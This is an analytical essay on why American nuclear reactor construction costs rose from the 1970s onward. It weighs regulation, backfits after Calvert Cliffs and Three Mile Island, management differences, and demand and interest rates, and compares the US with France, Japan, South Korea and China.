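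The factor of 1.6 is even harder to interpret, because building time also reflects idle crews and low morale. The agency called for detailed histories of individual plants to separate these effects from those of new rules.

Some of the delay came from the utilities' own decision to order larger reactors, which they expected to be cheaper per kilowatt. In the agency's equations, a reactor that was 1% larger would have cost about 0.6% less per kilowatt if it had taken the same time to build. But it took about 0.7% longer, which added about 0.85% to the cost and more than cancelled the saving. Regulators may have examined large reactors more closely, so this may not have been purely a business mistake.

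Plants under the same federal rules also differed widely in cost. Byron 1 in Illinois and Nine Mile Point 2 in New York were about the same size, and their owners started building them within three months of each other in 1975. Byron 1 cost $1,689 per kilowatt before financing. Nine Mile Point 2, still unfinished when the agency wrote, was expected to cost $3,610. Commonwealth Edison managed Byron's construction itself, and the agency found that utilities that did this had costs about 35% lower than those that hired an outside manager. That result depends mainly on Commonwealth Edison and Duke Power, so it may reflect those companies' skill more than the arrangement.

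Because of differences like these, Canterbery warns in *Cost savings from nuclear regulatory reform* against counting the cost of mismanagement as a cost of regulation. If a builder has to tear out bad work because an inspector rejects it, the bad work is the real cause of the expense, even though the inspection appears to be.

Cohen (1979) studied licensing cases since 1966 in which opponents of a plant had formally intervened. It found that intervention had a major effect on the licensing process and the cost of the plant but did not force any major design changes. At least some of the money spent on licensing therefore went to something other than new safety equipment, although the prospect of a challenge could have made utilities more careful beforehand.

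### Komanoff and the growing reactor fleet

The energy analyst Charles Komanoff argued in *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981) that safety rules kept multiplying because more safety problems came to light as utilities built more reactors, and regulators responded with new requirements. His evidence included the number of regulatory guides, in which the regulator described acceptable ways to design and build a plant. IFP's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023) quotes his count of 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978.

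The number of guides is a poor measure of cost, since one may require a new form and another a thicker wall. Komanoff's account of the physical changes is more informative. Builders strengthened structures and secured pipes to withstand earthquakes. They also added barriers and spread equipment out to keep a single fire or flood from disabling both a safety system and its backup. He cited an estimate by the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, that such changes had roughly doubled the labour, materials and equipment per unit of capacity during the 1970s and tripled the design work. The nuclear industry had an interest in blaming regulation, but the doubling is close to the agency's factor of 2.0 for reactors started eight years later.

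Komanoff also ran a regression on 46 reactors completed between 1972 and 1978, which the Energy Information Administration reproduces. In his equation, cost per kilowatt rises with the total capacity of the nuclear industry to the power of 0.577. Each doubling of the industry therefore multiplied the cost of a new plant by

2^0.577 ≈ 1.49

Engineering firms learned from experience. A firm's costs fell by about 7% each time it doubled the number of plants it had designed, but that saving was small compared with the 49% increase each time the industry doubled in size.

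Komanoff's results imply that costs rose by 13% a year, compared with the agency's 9.2%. The agency suggests that the different samples might explain the difference. Another likely reason is that Komanoff's equation has no term for building time, so his trend includes the cost of slower construction.

Komanoff preferred industry size to the date as a predictor of costs because it fitted the data slightly better and matched his theory. The theory makes the distinctive prediction that costs should level off if the industry stops growing, but he could not test this because the industry grew throughout the period he studied.

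One of his critics, Phung, complained in *Two views of the comparative escalation of nuclear and coal-fired power plant costs* that opponents of nuclear power ignored rising costs throughout the economy. Comparing nuclear plants with coal plants helps test this objection, because the builders of both faced much the same wages, interest rates and decline in productivity. In Multinational Monitor (1986), Komanoff cites a study from 1979–81, apparently his own, in which the average nuclear plant cost barely more than a coal plant at the start of the 1970s but over 1.5 times as much at the end. So something specific to nuclear power was raising its costs. The comparison probably understates this effect, because environmental rules were making coal plants more expensive too, and the later ones included expensive pollution controls.

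Komanoff was not neutral. In *Nuclear Power* (2026), he recalls telling an anti-nuclear rally in 1979 that the technology was finished in the United States. He now supports building more reactors, and in a forecast he co-wrote in September 2026, he blames much of Vogtle's cost on incompetent management by its lead owner. He had already found large differences between builders in a 1984 study of 34 unfinished plants. According to the Energy Information Administration, plants designed by one engineering firm, Stone & Webster, cost 30% more than others, and each plant a utility had already built reduced the cost of its next one by 7%.

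### What the 72% figure means

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction*, avoided the problem of finding a stand-in for regulation by examining what the extra money had paid for. They used a government database that estimated the cost of one standard type of Westinghouse plant in 1976 and again in 1987, divided into 61 accounts such as the turbine, the containment building and engineering services. An account's share of the increase is

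(its cost in 1987 − its cost in 1976) / (total cost in 1987 − total cost in 1976)

Indirect costs made up 72% of the increase. These are the costs of supporting construction, not of the materials, equipment and labour that go into the plant itself. The largest increases were in engineering and purchasing, on-site supervision, temporary buildings, and payroll insurance and taxes.

The 72% is the share of the increase that came from indirect costs, although people often take it as the share that regulation caused. Redrawing a pipe is an indirect cost whether the engineer does it because the rules have changed or because the first drawing was wrong. Extra steel in a wall is a direct cost, even when an earthquake rule is the only reason for it. Documentation also adds to direct costs. IFP cites an estimate that quality control accounts for 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41%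 of the cost of structural steel. Regulation's share could therefore be higher or lower than 72%.

The people who compiled the database did think that rules were a major cause. *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns* (Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) reports their conclusion that most of the increase came from "activities and practices related to meeting accountability type requirements". These included regulatory reviews, inspection and testing, but also project control and design review, which a careful owner would want on any multibillion-dollar project. The compilers also mentioned designers' reactions to new rules, inadequate time for engineering before construction, and low morale. Their opinion is good evidence that regulation mattered a great deal, but they did not calculate its share of the increase.

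Eash-Gates and colleagues also tested the common assumption that a reactor design gets cheaper to build with repetition. They found that costs rose as utilities built more plants of each of the four standard American designs with the most capacity. For three of the four, the first plant was the cheapest. But plants of the same design differed in many ways, so building identical plants might still have saved money.

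### Slower work on site

Costs rose partly because construction workers got less done per hour. In the government database, workers installed about 40% less steel and 50% less concrete per hour in 1987 than in 1976. Productivity also fell in the rest of the construction industry, but Eash-Gates and colleagues found that it fell five to six times as fast at nuclear plants, with a sharp drop after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

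Safety rules can slow workers down without adding any steel or concrete. IFP quotes a description of the Diablo Canyon plant in California, where crews could not simply move two parts that got in each other's way. Somebody had to document the conflict, an engineer had to evaluate it, and the crew had to wait for an approved drawing. The process took days or weeks and happened thousands of times.

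But workers also lost time for more ordinary reasons. In a 1980 survey, they reported losing 11 hours a week to missing materials or tools, 8 to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and 5.75 to redoing work. Missing tools are mostly a management problem. Workers may have had to redo work because of a new rule, a disagreement between inspectors or a mistake, and the survey's totals do not separate these causes.

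Eash-Gates and colleagues estimated how much safety rules contributed to the cost of one component, the containment building, a steel and concrete structure that keeps radioactive material from escaping in an accident. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to "process interference, safety", meaning disruption of the work by inspectors and other safety staff, and about 30% to research and development, which includes redesigns. They attributed most of the remaining 40% or so to a decline in workers' performance that no rule had directly required.

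The first of these figures covers only the containment building, whose direct cost was 3–4% of a plant's cost, and it covers the period to 2017. IFP presents it as showing that regulation caused at least 30% of the rise in the cost of nuclear plants between 1976 and 1988. About 80% of the building's cost increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design with a steel shell five times as thick.

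The 30% also depends on judgement. For the years up to 1987, the researchers knew how much productivity had fallen, but they had to divide the effect between interference, research and declining performance using patents, articles and engineering knowledge. The share they gave to research and development seems small given how much of the increase followed the redesign, although they also credited it with the cheaper steel that the redesign allowed. Safety was also one reason for the redesign. The 30% is therefore best understood as an estimate of disruption on site, and the full effect of safety rules on the containment building was probably larger.

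### The range of estimates

Soon Paik and William Schriver tried to isolate the effect of regulation by adding an index of its impact to an earlier cost model. According to the Energy Information Administration's summary, they found that plants started in 1974 cost 55% more than those started in 1967, and would have cost 69% more if larger plants and growing experience had not held costs down. IFP gives a figure of 176% from a 1980 study, apparently the same one, but this does not match the agency's summary. Because the index rises every year, it also picks up the effects of anything else that was rising, just as using the calendar year would.

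Forsyth and colleagues modelled the gap in cost and construction time between a well-run plant and a typical one of the same size, both entering service in 1987. The well-run plant cost $1.46 billion before financing and took 72 months to build. The typical plant cost $2.53 billion and took 98 months. In their model the regulator caused 22% of the extra cost, including financing, and 13% of the delay. They assumed the regulator was to blame for all the rework caused by starting with an unfinished design, which seems harsh, since utilities chose when to start. On the other hand, the model leaves out the cost of the safety standards themselves, because both plants had to meet the standards of the time.

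| Evidence | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear compared with coal plants, 1970s (Multinational Monitor) | Relative cost rose by a factor of about 1.5 | Includes mismanagement specific to nuclear plants; coal plants faced new rules too |
| Paik and Schriver, starts in 1967 and 1974 | Factor of about 1.7 | Includes anything else that rose along with their index |
| Start date alone, over eight years (Energy Information Administration) | Factor of about 2.0 | Leaves out most effects of rules changed during construction; includes unrelated trends |
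| Start date and building time together (Energy Information Administration) | Factor of about 3.2 | Blames regulation for every delay |
| Typical compared with well-run plant, 1987 (Forsyth and colleagues) | 22% of the extra cost | Leaves out standards that both plants met |
| Containment building, 1976–2017 (Eash-Gates and colleagues) | About 30% of the increase | Covers one component and only disruption on site |

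The last two estimates are shares of particular cost increases, so they cannot be combined with the others. The rest suggest that safety rules made a reactor started in the mid-1970s between 1.5 and 2 times as expensive as one started in the late 1960s. Since overnight cost rose by a factor of 3.8, regulation would account for about 30% to 50% of the increase, using the same logarithmic method as for drugs. Regulation's share could be higher if rule changes during construction caused much of the delay. But if safety rules had tripled the cost, bad management could explain almost none of the increase, which is hard to believe when one plant cost twice as much as another under the same rules.

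Even the low end of this range is a large effect. Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* accuses progressive supporters of nuclear power of denying that regulation had any significant effect on costs, and any such denial is wrong. The essay also argues that people have wildly overstated the dangers of low-dose radiation. If so, some of the rules may have added very little safety, but none of these cost studies measured the rules' benefits.

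The best defence of the rules is that the early plants were too cheap. Canterbery points out that stricter regulation makes utilities pay for risks that would otherwise fall on other people. Designers had overlooked some of those risks. According to IFP, they had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near the San Andreas fault, and there were no design requirements for tornadoes until a company applied to build where tornadoes were common. Utilities might have fixed some of these problems without being required to, if only to protect their investment. To the extent that they would have, comparing later plants with those of the 1960s overstates how much the rules added to costs.

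## Rules changed during construction, and reactor costs in other countries

The estimate that safety rules made a mid-1970s reactor 1.5 to 2 times as expensive mostly leaves out the cost of rule changes during construction. Such a change can cost several times as much as the equipment it requires.

### How a backfit raises the cost of a plant

When a regulator orders a backfit, engineers have to work out what the new requirement means for that plant and redraw the affected parts. Pipes, cables and supports share the same rooms, so moving one often means moving others. If crews have already poured the concrete or welded the pipe, they have to tear it out. While other crews wait for the new drawings, the utility keeps paying for them, their supervisors and rented cranes. Inspectors then check the new work and recheck any sound work that the demolition disturbed. All this time, the utility pays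 interest on what it has already spent.

Suppose a utility has spent half of a $1 billion budget when a new rule requires equipment that would have cost $20 million in the original design. Redesign, demolition and repeated inspection add $40 million. The change also delays the plant by a year, which adds $40 million in idle labour and site expenses and, at 10% interest, $50 million in interest on the $500 million already spent. The rule therefore adds $150 million in total, but only $100 million of that appears in the overnight cost, which excludes interest.

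Late rework doesn't always come from a new rule. In a comment on Pielke's essay, a reader who says he was the NRC's project manager for the Shoreham plant in New York recalls that its owner had to put up a new building for three emergency generators at the very end of licensing, because the original supplier had ignored the quality requirements for the engines. Shoreham is the most expensive American reactor in the data from *Nuclear reactors' construction costs* (Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, 2013), at about 14 times the cost per kilowatt of the cheapest.

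### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force from January 1970, required federal agencies to weigh the environmental effects of their decisions. The Atomic Energy Commission applied it narrowly. According to the NRC's official history, the commission feared long licensing delays, and reactor applications had already "all but overwhelmed" its staff. The owner of a plant with a construction permit but no operating licence had to file an environmental report, but the commission would not consider ordering changes based on it until the plant was finished.

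Opponents of the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland sued and won in July 1971. In *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee, Inc. v. U.S. Atomic Energy Commission* (1971), the D.C. Circuit reasoned that changes to a finished plant might be so expensive that the commission would probably tolerate the damage instead. It told the commission to consider backfits, and even a temporary halt to construction, while changes were still affordable. The court wanted to avoid the most expensive backfits, but half-built plants would still incur some of the cost.

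According to Resources' *Calvert Cliffs*, an account from late 1971, the commission had to reconsider applications for 97 reactors, about a third of them under construction. The commission did not appeal the ruling, but it also did not stop construction across the industry. It let work at Calvert Cliffs continue, partly because stopping would have been very expensive. The ruling had a larger effect on licensing. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* (Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it added about two years to every licensing decision then pending. The Breakthrough Institute reports that reactors completed under the new rules took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more than those completed before the ruling.

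The ruling was about environmental damage, such as heated water killing fish, since the commission already regulated radiation, so that 25% should not be treated as the cost of a safety rule. Utilities had also begun to deal with the heat themselves. According to the NRC's history, most nuclear plants planned or under construction on inland waterways by 1971 included cooling systems, because lawsuits and delays had come to cost more than cooling towers.

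Safety rules were changing at the same time. A month before the ruling, the commission issued interim standards for emergency cooling, after small-scale tests in which about 90% of the emergency water escaped through the simulated break without reaching the core. Licensing had also been slowing for years. Longstreth and colleagues report that the average wait for a construction permit rose from 13 months in 1966 to 37 months in 1970, while the licensing and inspection caseload grew sixfold and staff grew by only 50%. Hiring more reviewers could have shortened that wait without weakening any standard.

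### The orders that followed Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators did not realise that the reactor was losing cooling water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half of the core melted.

The NRC issued no new operating licences until February 1980. Longstreth and colleagues describe tighter requirements for operators, new emergency planning rules and two resident inspectors at every plant. These changes mostly affected how utilities ran their plants. The Breakthrough Institute also describes hundreds of new requirements for equipment such as containment, fire protection, backup cooling and shutdown systems. These were backfits for plants already running or under construction.

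The two reactors at Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania are often used as an example. The first received its operating licence in 1976, six years after its construction permit. The second received its operating licence in 1987, thirteen years after its 1974 permit. The pause in licensing lasted less than a year, so it explains little of the difference. Changes to the plant during construction could explain much more, but so could an owner that did not need the electricity soon.

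A separate dispute is whether the new requirements were worth their cost. The presidential commission that investigated the accident criticised the NRC for concentrating on licensing to the detriment of safety. The Breakthrough Institute points out that people living within 50 miles received an average dose of about a sixth of a chest X-ray, and that long-term studies found no detectable harm to health. It concludes that the new rules could improve safety only slightly. But the containment building kept this accident from becoming a disaster, and one such case is weak evidence about how often other accidents would have been worse.

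### Why plants finished after the accident cost 2.8 times as much

The most quoted figures on the accident's effect come from a 2016 study by Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. Lovering and Nordhaus worked at the Breakthrough Institute, which advocates nuclear power. According to the Breakthrough Institute's *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors*, they collected overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all reactors ever built. Earlier studies had mostly covered the United States and France.

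American reactors that were under construction at the time of the accident and completed later had a median overnight cost 2.8 times as high as those completed before it, and a median building time 2.2 times as long. This later group made up about a third of the American fleet, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*. Within the group, plants that took longer to build also had higher overnight costs. Overnight cost excludes interest, so the researchers inferred that licensing delays and backfits were making the work itself more expensive.

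Pielke goes further and treats the 2.8 as a premium that regulators produced by ordering changes during construction. The comparison can't support that, partly because it sorts plants by whether they were finished before the accident, which tends to put slower plants in the "after" group. Suppose nine utilities each start a plant in January 1972, and the plants take 4, 5, 6 and so on up to 12 years to build. The four fastest are finished by January 1979, with a median time of 5.5 years. The other five have a median of 10 years, 1.8 times as long, even though the accident had no effect in this example. Slow plants also tend to cost more, so the same sorting raises the cost ratio.

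The plants finished later had usually started later too, and costs had been rising with each starting year well before 1979. The Energy Information Administration estimated this increase at about 9% a year for plants that took equally long to build. If the two groups started five years apart on average, this trend would make the later group about 1.55 times as expensive even without an accident.

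Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel allowed for more of these differences. They modeled building time and overnight cost in separate equations for 128 American and French reactors or pairs of reactors, accounting for reactor size, the builder's experience, the mix of designs and the expected growth in electricity demand. They estimated that halving expected demand growth would more than double a plant's building time, presumably because a utility that doesn't need the power has little reason to hurry.

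With all this held constant, the accident had no significant direct effect on American construction costs, but it lengthened building times by a factor of

e^0.272 ≈ 1.31

In their main model, a 1% longer building time raises overnight cost by 1.93%, so the delay multiplied costs by

1.31^1.93 ≈ 1.7

In a second model, which also accounts for patents, the factor is only about 1.3. Both factors are far below 2.8, but they may still be too high, since the paper describes the affected reactors as those "installed afterwards", which suggests that it, too, sorted them by completion date. They also cover everything that changed for American builders after the accident, including how cautious the utilities became. However, none of these figures includes interest or the plants that utilities abandoned, so the accident's full cost to the industry was higher than they imply.

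Costs also varied widely among plants that faced the same new rules, which again points to differences in management. St. Lucie 2 in Florida took just six years to build and cost about $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars, which the Breakthrough Institute describes as relatively competitive. In Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's data, reactors completed in 1986 cost from about €2,000 per kilowatt at Catawba 2 to €6,250 at Hope Creek.

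### The dispute over the 2016 study

Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus concluded more broadly from their data that nuclear technology has "no inherent cost escalation trend". Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, who had published earlier work on American and French costs, objected to almost every part of the study in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”* (2016). They argued that leaving out interest hides one of the main ways slow construction raises costs. At 8% interest, a plant whose spending is spread evenly over five years costs about 22% more than its overnight cost, and one whose spending is spread over twelve years costs about 64% more.

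Koomey and colleagues also criticised the data. The French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and pre-operating costs, on a total of €83 billion before interest. South Korea was the only country whose costs clearly fell in the modern era, and its figures came from its own nuclear utility without an independent audit. The early American reactors that made costs appear to fall at first were small demonstration plants with little relevance to modern reactors. Koomey and colleagues accepted that Three Mile Island had raised costs, partly through regulation, but warned against overstating its effect. Before the accident, utilities had already dropped 40% of the American projects they would eventually cancel.

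Lovering, Nordhaus and Yip (2017) replied in *Apples and oranges* that financing differs so much between countries and periods that including it would hide any trend in construction costs. Lovering had made a similar point in an interview with Reimers (2016), *A Conversation with Jessica Lovering*. She added that the study used every number the researchers could verify, and that it showed rising costs in the United States, Germany, Canada and Japan, which would be odd if it had picked only favourable cases.

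Koomey and colleagues' measure is the better guide to whether a plant is worth building, because it includes the interest an investor has to pay. Overnight cost leaves out interest, so it doesn't show the full cost of a delay, but it is better for finding out why the work itself became more expensive. The Breakthrough Institute's page on the study now offers the data for download, which answers the complaint that nobody could check them. But the claim that costs need not rise still depends heavily on the South Korean utility's figures, which are weak evidence for it.

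### France, Japan, South Korea and China

| Country | Average building time | Overnight cost |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 9.3 years | Rose about tenfold from the 1960s to the 2000s |
| France | 6.5 years | Rose by a factor of 1.5 to 2.4 |
| Japan | 4.1 years | $1,300–2,400 per kW by the late 1970s; $2,200–5,700 from the 1980s |
| South Korea | 4.9 years | $3,500 per kW for the first reactor; $1,762–2,061 for those started in 2008–13 |
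| China | 5–6 years | $5,180 per kW for a 1987 plant; about $1,300 for the newest |

The building times come from Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel, except China's, which comes from *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025), as does the American cost trend. Pielke compiled the dollar figures, in 2010 prices, from Liu and colleagues' data and the 2016 study. Exchange rates and inflation make comparisons of cost levels between countries unreliable, so the trend within each country is more informative.

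France is the most useful comparison because it built a large fleet over roughly the same decades. In 2010, Grubler estimated from the utility's annual investment reports that French costs rose by a factor of 3.5. After the national audit office published actual costs, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *Revisiting the cost escalation curse of nuclear power*, put the increase from the first pair of reactors to the last at a factor of about 1.5. The size of the increase depends on which plants are compared, since the second-to-last pair cost almost twice as much as the first. With the missing engineering costs restored, Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's figures show a rise from €920 to €2,200 per kilowatt between 1980 and 2000, a factor of 2.4.

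French costs rose too, under a single state utility and much steadier rules. Most of the rise came from the utility's move to larger and more complicated designs. It added safety improvements gradually to new reactors, so a stricter standard usually reached a French plant before construction began. This is the best evidence in the comparison that the timing of a requirement matters as well as its strictness. Savings from repeating designs may have hidden part of the rise. Berthélemy, in *How to reduce the construction costs of Gen-III nuclear reactors?*, finds a steeper French trend after removing the savings from building larger reactors and repeating designs.

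Japan built reactors the fastest, but its costs roughly doubled between the 1970s and the later reactors and varied much more from plant to plant. South Korea is the clearest case of falling costs; costs there fell about 40% from its first reactor to its most recent. Its newest reactors took longer and cost somewhat more than those just before them, partly because of a 2012 scandal over the certification of parts.

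### Were American rules the difference?

Comparing the United States with these countries does not show how much unstable rules cost, because the countries differed in other important ways. France and South Korea each had one utility that ordered and managed every reactor, and both repeated their designs. The United States had dozens of utilities and several suppliers, and almost no two of its plants were alike.

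Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tried to measure how much standard reactor designs save. They found that a builder's costs fell with experience of the same design, while experience with other designs made construction slower. They put the saving on the second reactor of a design at 12.4%. That figure is somewhat high, because it multiplies the effect of a 1% increase in experience by 100 to represent a doubling. Compounding the effect gives a saving of about 8%.

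Building fewer designs at once also made construction faster. By their estimates, American reactors as uniform as French ones would have taken about 17% less time to build and cost 18–30% less. American and French plants cost about 23% less when the utility managed the engineering itself, as was always the case in France. But Britain, which scored highest of the six countries on their measure of uniformity, took 8.6 years to build an average reactor, nearly as long as the United States. The Breakthrough Institute reports that South Korea's nine imported reactors, of three different designs, cost about as much as many of the standard ones that followed.

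American costs rose about tenfold while French costs about doubled, a roughly fivefold difference. Uniform designs and in-house management together might account for a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. That leaves a factor of about 3 for other differences, including backfits, weak demand, poor site management and falling productivity in the United States. Regulation could be a large part of that, but we can't tell how large from this comparison.

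Regulation and design also cannot be fully separated, because the cost of engineering fixes to meet a safety order depends on how many reactor designs a country has. Lovering told Reimers that after Three Mile Island, American utilities had to improvise a different fix for almost every plant. France had many reactors under construction at the time of the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, but could apply a smaller set of fixes to all of them. If working out a fix costs $20 million and a country has 50 plants, the total is $1 billion when every plant is different and $100 million when there are five designs.

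Liu and colleagues favour a different explanation for China. They find that costs there halved by the early 2000s and then stayed fairly stable, which they attribute mostly to replacing imported equipment with Chinese equipment. They report that some parts, such as tubes, cranes and pumps, cost half as much when made in China, and that plants with a higher share of domestic content were markedly cheaper. They also credit stable rules, cheap state financing and steady orders.

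The Chinese evidence is useful but uncertain. In a seminar recorded in the Belfer Center's *Breaking the Cost Escalation Curse on Nuclear Power*, Liu explains that he took total costs from news reports, company documents and environmental filings, then estimated overnight costs by assuming a 3.5% interest rate. Domestic content and builders' experience rose together, so their effects are hard to separate, much as the effects of regulation and the passage of time were in the American studies. Because Chinese rules changed little during most of these projects, the data can't show what changing them would have cost. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, China moved to designs with more safety features, and the first plants of each new type were slower to build and more expensive. One of them, Taishan, finished about 70% over its initial cost estimate.

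A lack of cheaper domestic parts cannot explain the rise in American reactor costs in the 1970s, because American firms already supplied most of the equipment. The loss of suppliers and skilled workers may explain much more about what happened when the United States tried to build reactors again.

### Vogtle

Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia are the test case for building under the NRC's combined licence for construction and operation. Pielke puts their overnight cost at about $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars, nearly a third below the cost with financing. In 2010 dollars, the overnight cost is about $7,730 per kilowatt, roughly two and a half times that of St. Lucie 2.

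Pielke summarises a Department of Energy report that traces the overruns to four failures. Factories delivered large prefabricated sections late or incomplete. Between 40% and 80% of some components failed their tests and needed rework. The builders started before enough of the engineering was finished, and many workers had no experience because American companies had built hardly any reactors for 30 years. None of these was a rule change during construction. Unit 4 went more smoothly and cost less than Unit 3, as one would expect if inexperience was a large part of the problem.

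France had similar trouble at Flamanville with its own new design, the EPR. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel report that the estimated cost rose from about €3 billion in 2009 to €8.5 billion by the end of 2012, even though France had one utility and a long record of standard designs. Safety standards account for some of the EPR's cost, since it has two containment structures and four independent backup cooling systems, but they don't explain why the estimate nearly tripled after the design was chosen.

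Regulation may still have contributed indirectly to Vogtle's problems. More components fail when the tests are more demanding, and a manufacturer with few nuclear orders has little reason to learn to pass them. The cost of meeting safety rules was also one of the causes of the 30-year gap in construction.

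## Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities ordered 42 reactors in 1973, four in 1975, two in 1978 and none in the next 25 years, according to the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. The long gap in construction therefore began with a collapse in orders.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled | Construction permits | Full-power licences |
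|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960–65 | 14 | 0 | 13 | 12 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 14 | 3 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 8 | 6 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 14 | 15 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 23 | 15 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 9 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 9 | 7 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 | 15 | 4 |
| 1978 | 2 | 13 | 13 | 4 |
| 1979 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
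| 1980 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| 1981 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 4 |
| 1983–89 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 37 |
| 1990–96 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Full-power licences are the closest measure of completions here, although most reactors took a little longer to start operating.

Reactor orders collapsed well before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. They averaged 36 a year in 1972–74 and about three a year in 1975–78. Koomey and Nathan Hultman note in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that utilities later cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

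Of the 124 cancellations, 53 (43%) came before 1979, so the Three Mile Island accident that year cannot have caused them. Hultman and Koomey (2013) give a similar figure, 40%, in *Three Mile Island* and argue that the industry was already in serious economic trouble. Earlier safety rules could still have caused those cancellations, since they had been multiplying throughout the 1970s.

Poberejsky and Gex (2024) argue instead that the accident turned the public against nuclear power and halted the growth of the American fleet. They also argue that replacing fossil fuels with nuclear power could have avoided 2.3 million premature deaths. The fleet actually grew from 69 reactors at the end of 1979 to 112 in 1990, as utilities finished plants they had already ordered. Cancellations did rise, from about 8 a year in 1972–78 to 12 a year in 1979–82, and the accident may have prevented a later revival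 in orders. But interest rates peaked in 1979–82 and utilities had far more generating capacity than they needed, so it is hard to believe they would have resumed ordering many reactors even without the accident.

### Electricity demand and interest rates

American electricity use grew by about 7% a year from 1960 until the early 1970s. After the oil shocks of 1973 and 1979, growth fell to around 3%. Demand rises by 97% over ten years at 7% growth, compared with 34% at 3%, so a utility planning a decade ahead needs only about a third as much new capacity at the lower rate.

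Many utilities had also already built more capacity than they needed. Utilities normally aim for a reserve margin of 15–20%, meaning their plants can produce that much more than customers use at peak demand. Koomey reports that the national margin jumped to 27% in 1974 and 35% in 1975, then stayed between 30% and 41% through 1984. With demand growing by 3% a year, a margin of 35% would take four years to shrink to 20% even if nobody finished another plant.

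The timing closely fits the collapse in orders. A spokesman for the Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, said at the time that utilities "suddenly found that they were overcommitted". The statement carries some weight because the group was also blaming safety rules for the rising cost of reactors.

Weak demand was partly a result of expensive power plants, which raise electricity prices and lead customers to use less. Weak demand also reduces the need for every kind of power plant, so it does not explain why a utility that still needed one would choose coal.

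High interest rates fit the timing less well. They peaked at around 20% between 1979 and 1981, after orders had stopped, and inflation had exceeded them in several of the preceding years. They explain the 42 cancellations of 1980–82 much better, when utilities had to decide whether to keep borrowing for half-built plants.

### Coal, gas and who paid when a plant went wrong

In the 1970s, coal was the main alternative to nuclear power, and nuclear plants became much more expensive than coal plants, partly because of safety rules. Those rules probably reduced orders mainly by making a reactor the worse choice for utilities that still needed a large new plant.

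Gas became important later. Nuclear output has stayed flat since 2000, while gas generation has more than tripled. Pielke reports that new gas plants cost an average of $898 per kilowatt in 2023 and take two to three years to build. He says a reactor costs 15 to 20 times as much, and blames a set of federal rules for much of the gap. That ratio uses Vogtle's cost including financing. The ratio falls to about nine with the government's estimate for a new large reactor, which excludes financing. Much of the remaining gap would exist under any rules, because a gas plant is simpler and has no reactor core to cool or contain.

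A gas plant's owner instead takes a risk on fuel prices. By Pielke's figures, fuel for a megawatt-hour of electricity cost about $13 in 2020 and $44 in 2022. A utility can respond to high fuel prices by running a gas plant less, but it cannot recover the money it has spent on a reactor.

State utility commissions influenced who bore that loss. They set most private utilities' prices, and in the 1980s several refused to let utilities charge customers for part of the cost of finished reactors. A utility that expects such a refusal has good reason not to order another plant. But the big refusals came after orders had stopped, so they can explain the lack of a recovery much better than the original collapse. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned company whose prices no state commission sets, also stopped work on three reactors. It eventually finished one, Watts Bar 2, which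 came on line in 2016, 43 years after construction began, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner whom Koomey quotes, blames a 1978 law that opened electricity generation to independent producers. In a competitive market, investors lose money if a plant runs over budget, whereas a monopoly utility could usually pass the cost on to its customers. This explanation also fits the later period better, because production by companies other than utilities kept falling until 1979, when it reached 71 billion kilowatt-hours, and then rose to almost 400 billion by 1995.

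### Local opposition

People who live near a reactor bear most of the risk of an accident, while its electricity may go to customers hundreds of miles away. Local politicians therefore have a reason to oppose a plant even if it benefits the country as a whole. At Diablo Canyon in California, protests drew record crowds, and state agencies gave opponents further chances to intervene. The plant opened about a decade later than its owner first projected.

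Benson (2019), in *The Subnational Political Economy of Power Plants*, tested whether state politics had a similar effect elsewhere. The study compared 111 nuclear and 116 coal plants that American utilities began building mostly in the 1960s and 1970s, allowing for differences in size, starting date, state income and other factors. Where state policy was one standard deviation more liberal, overnight cost was higher by a factor of

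e^0.187 ≈ 1.21

Reactors in those states also took about 8% longer to build. Coal plants there cost 3% more and took 4% longer to build, but neither increase was statistically distinguishable from zero. Benson suggests that opposition to nuclear power explains the difference, since if all construction in those states were expensive, coal plants should have been too.

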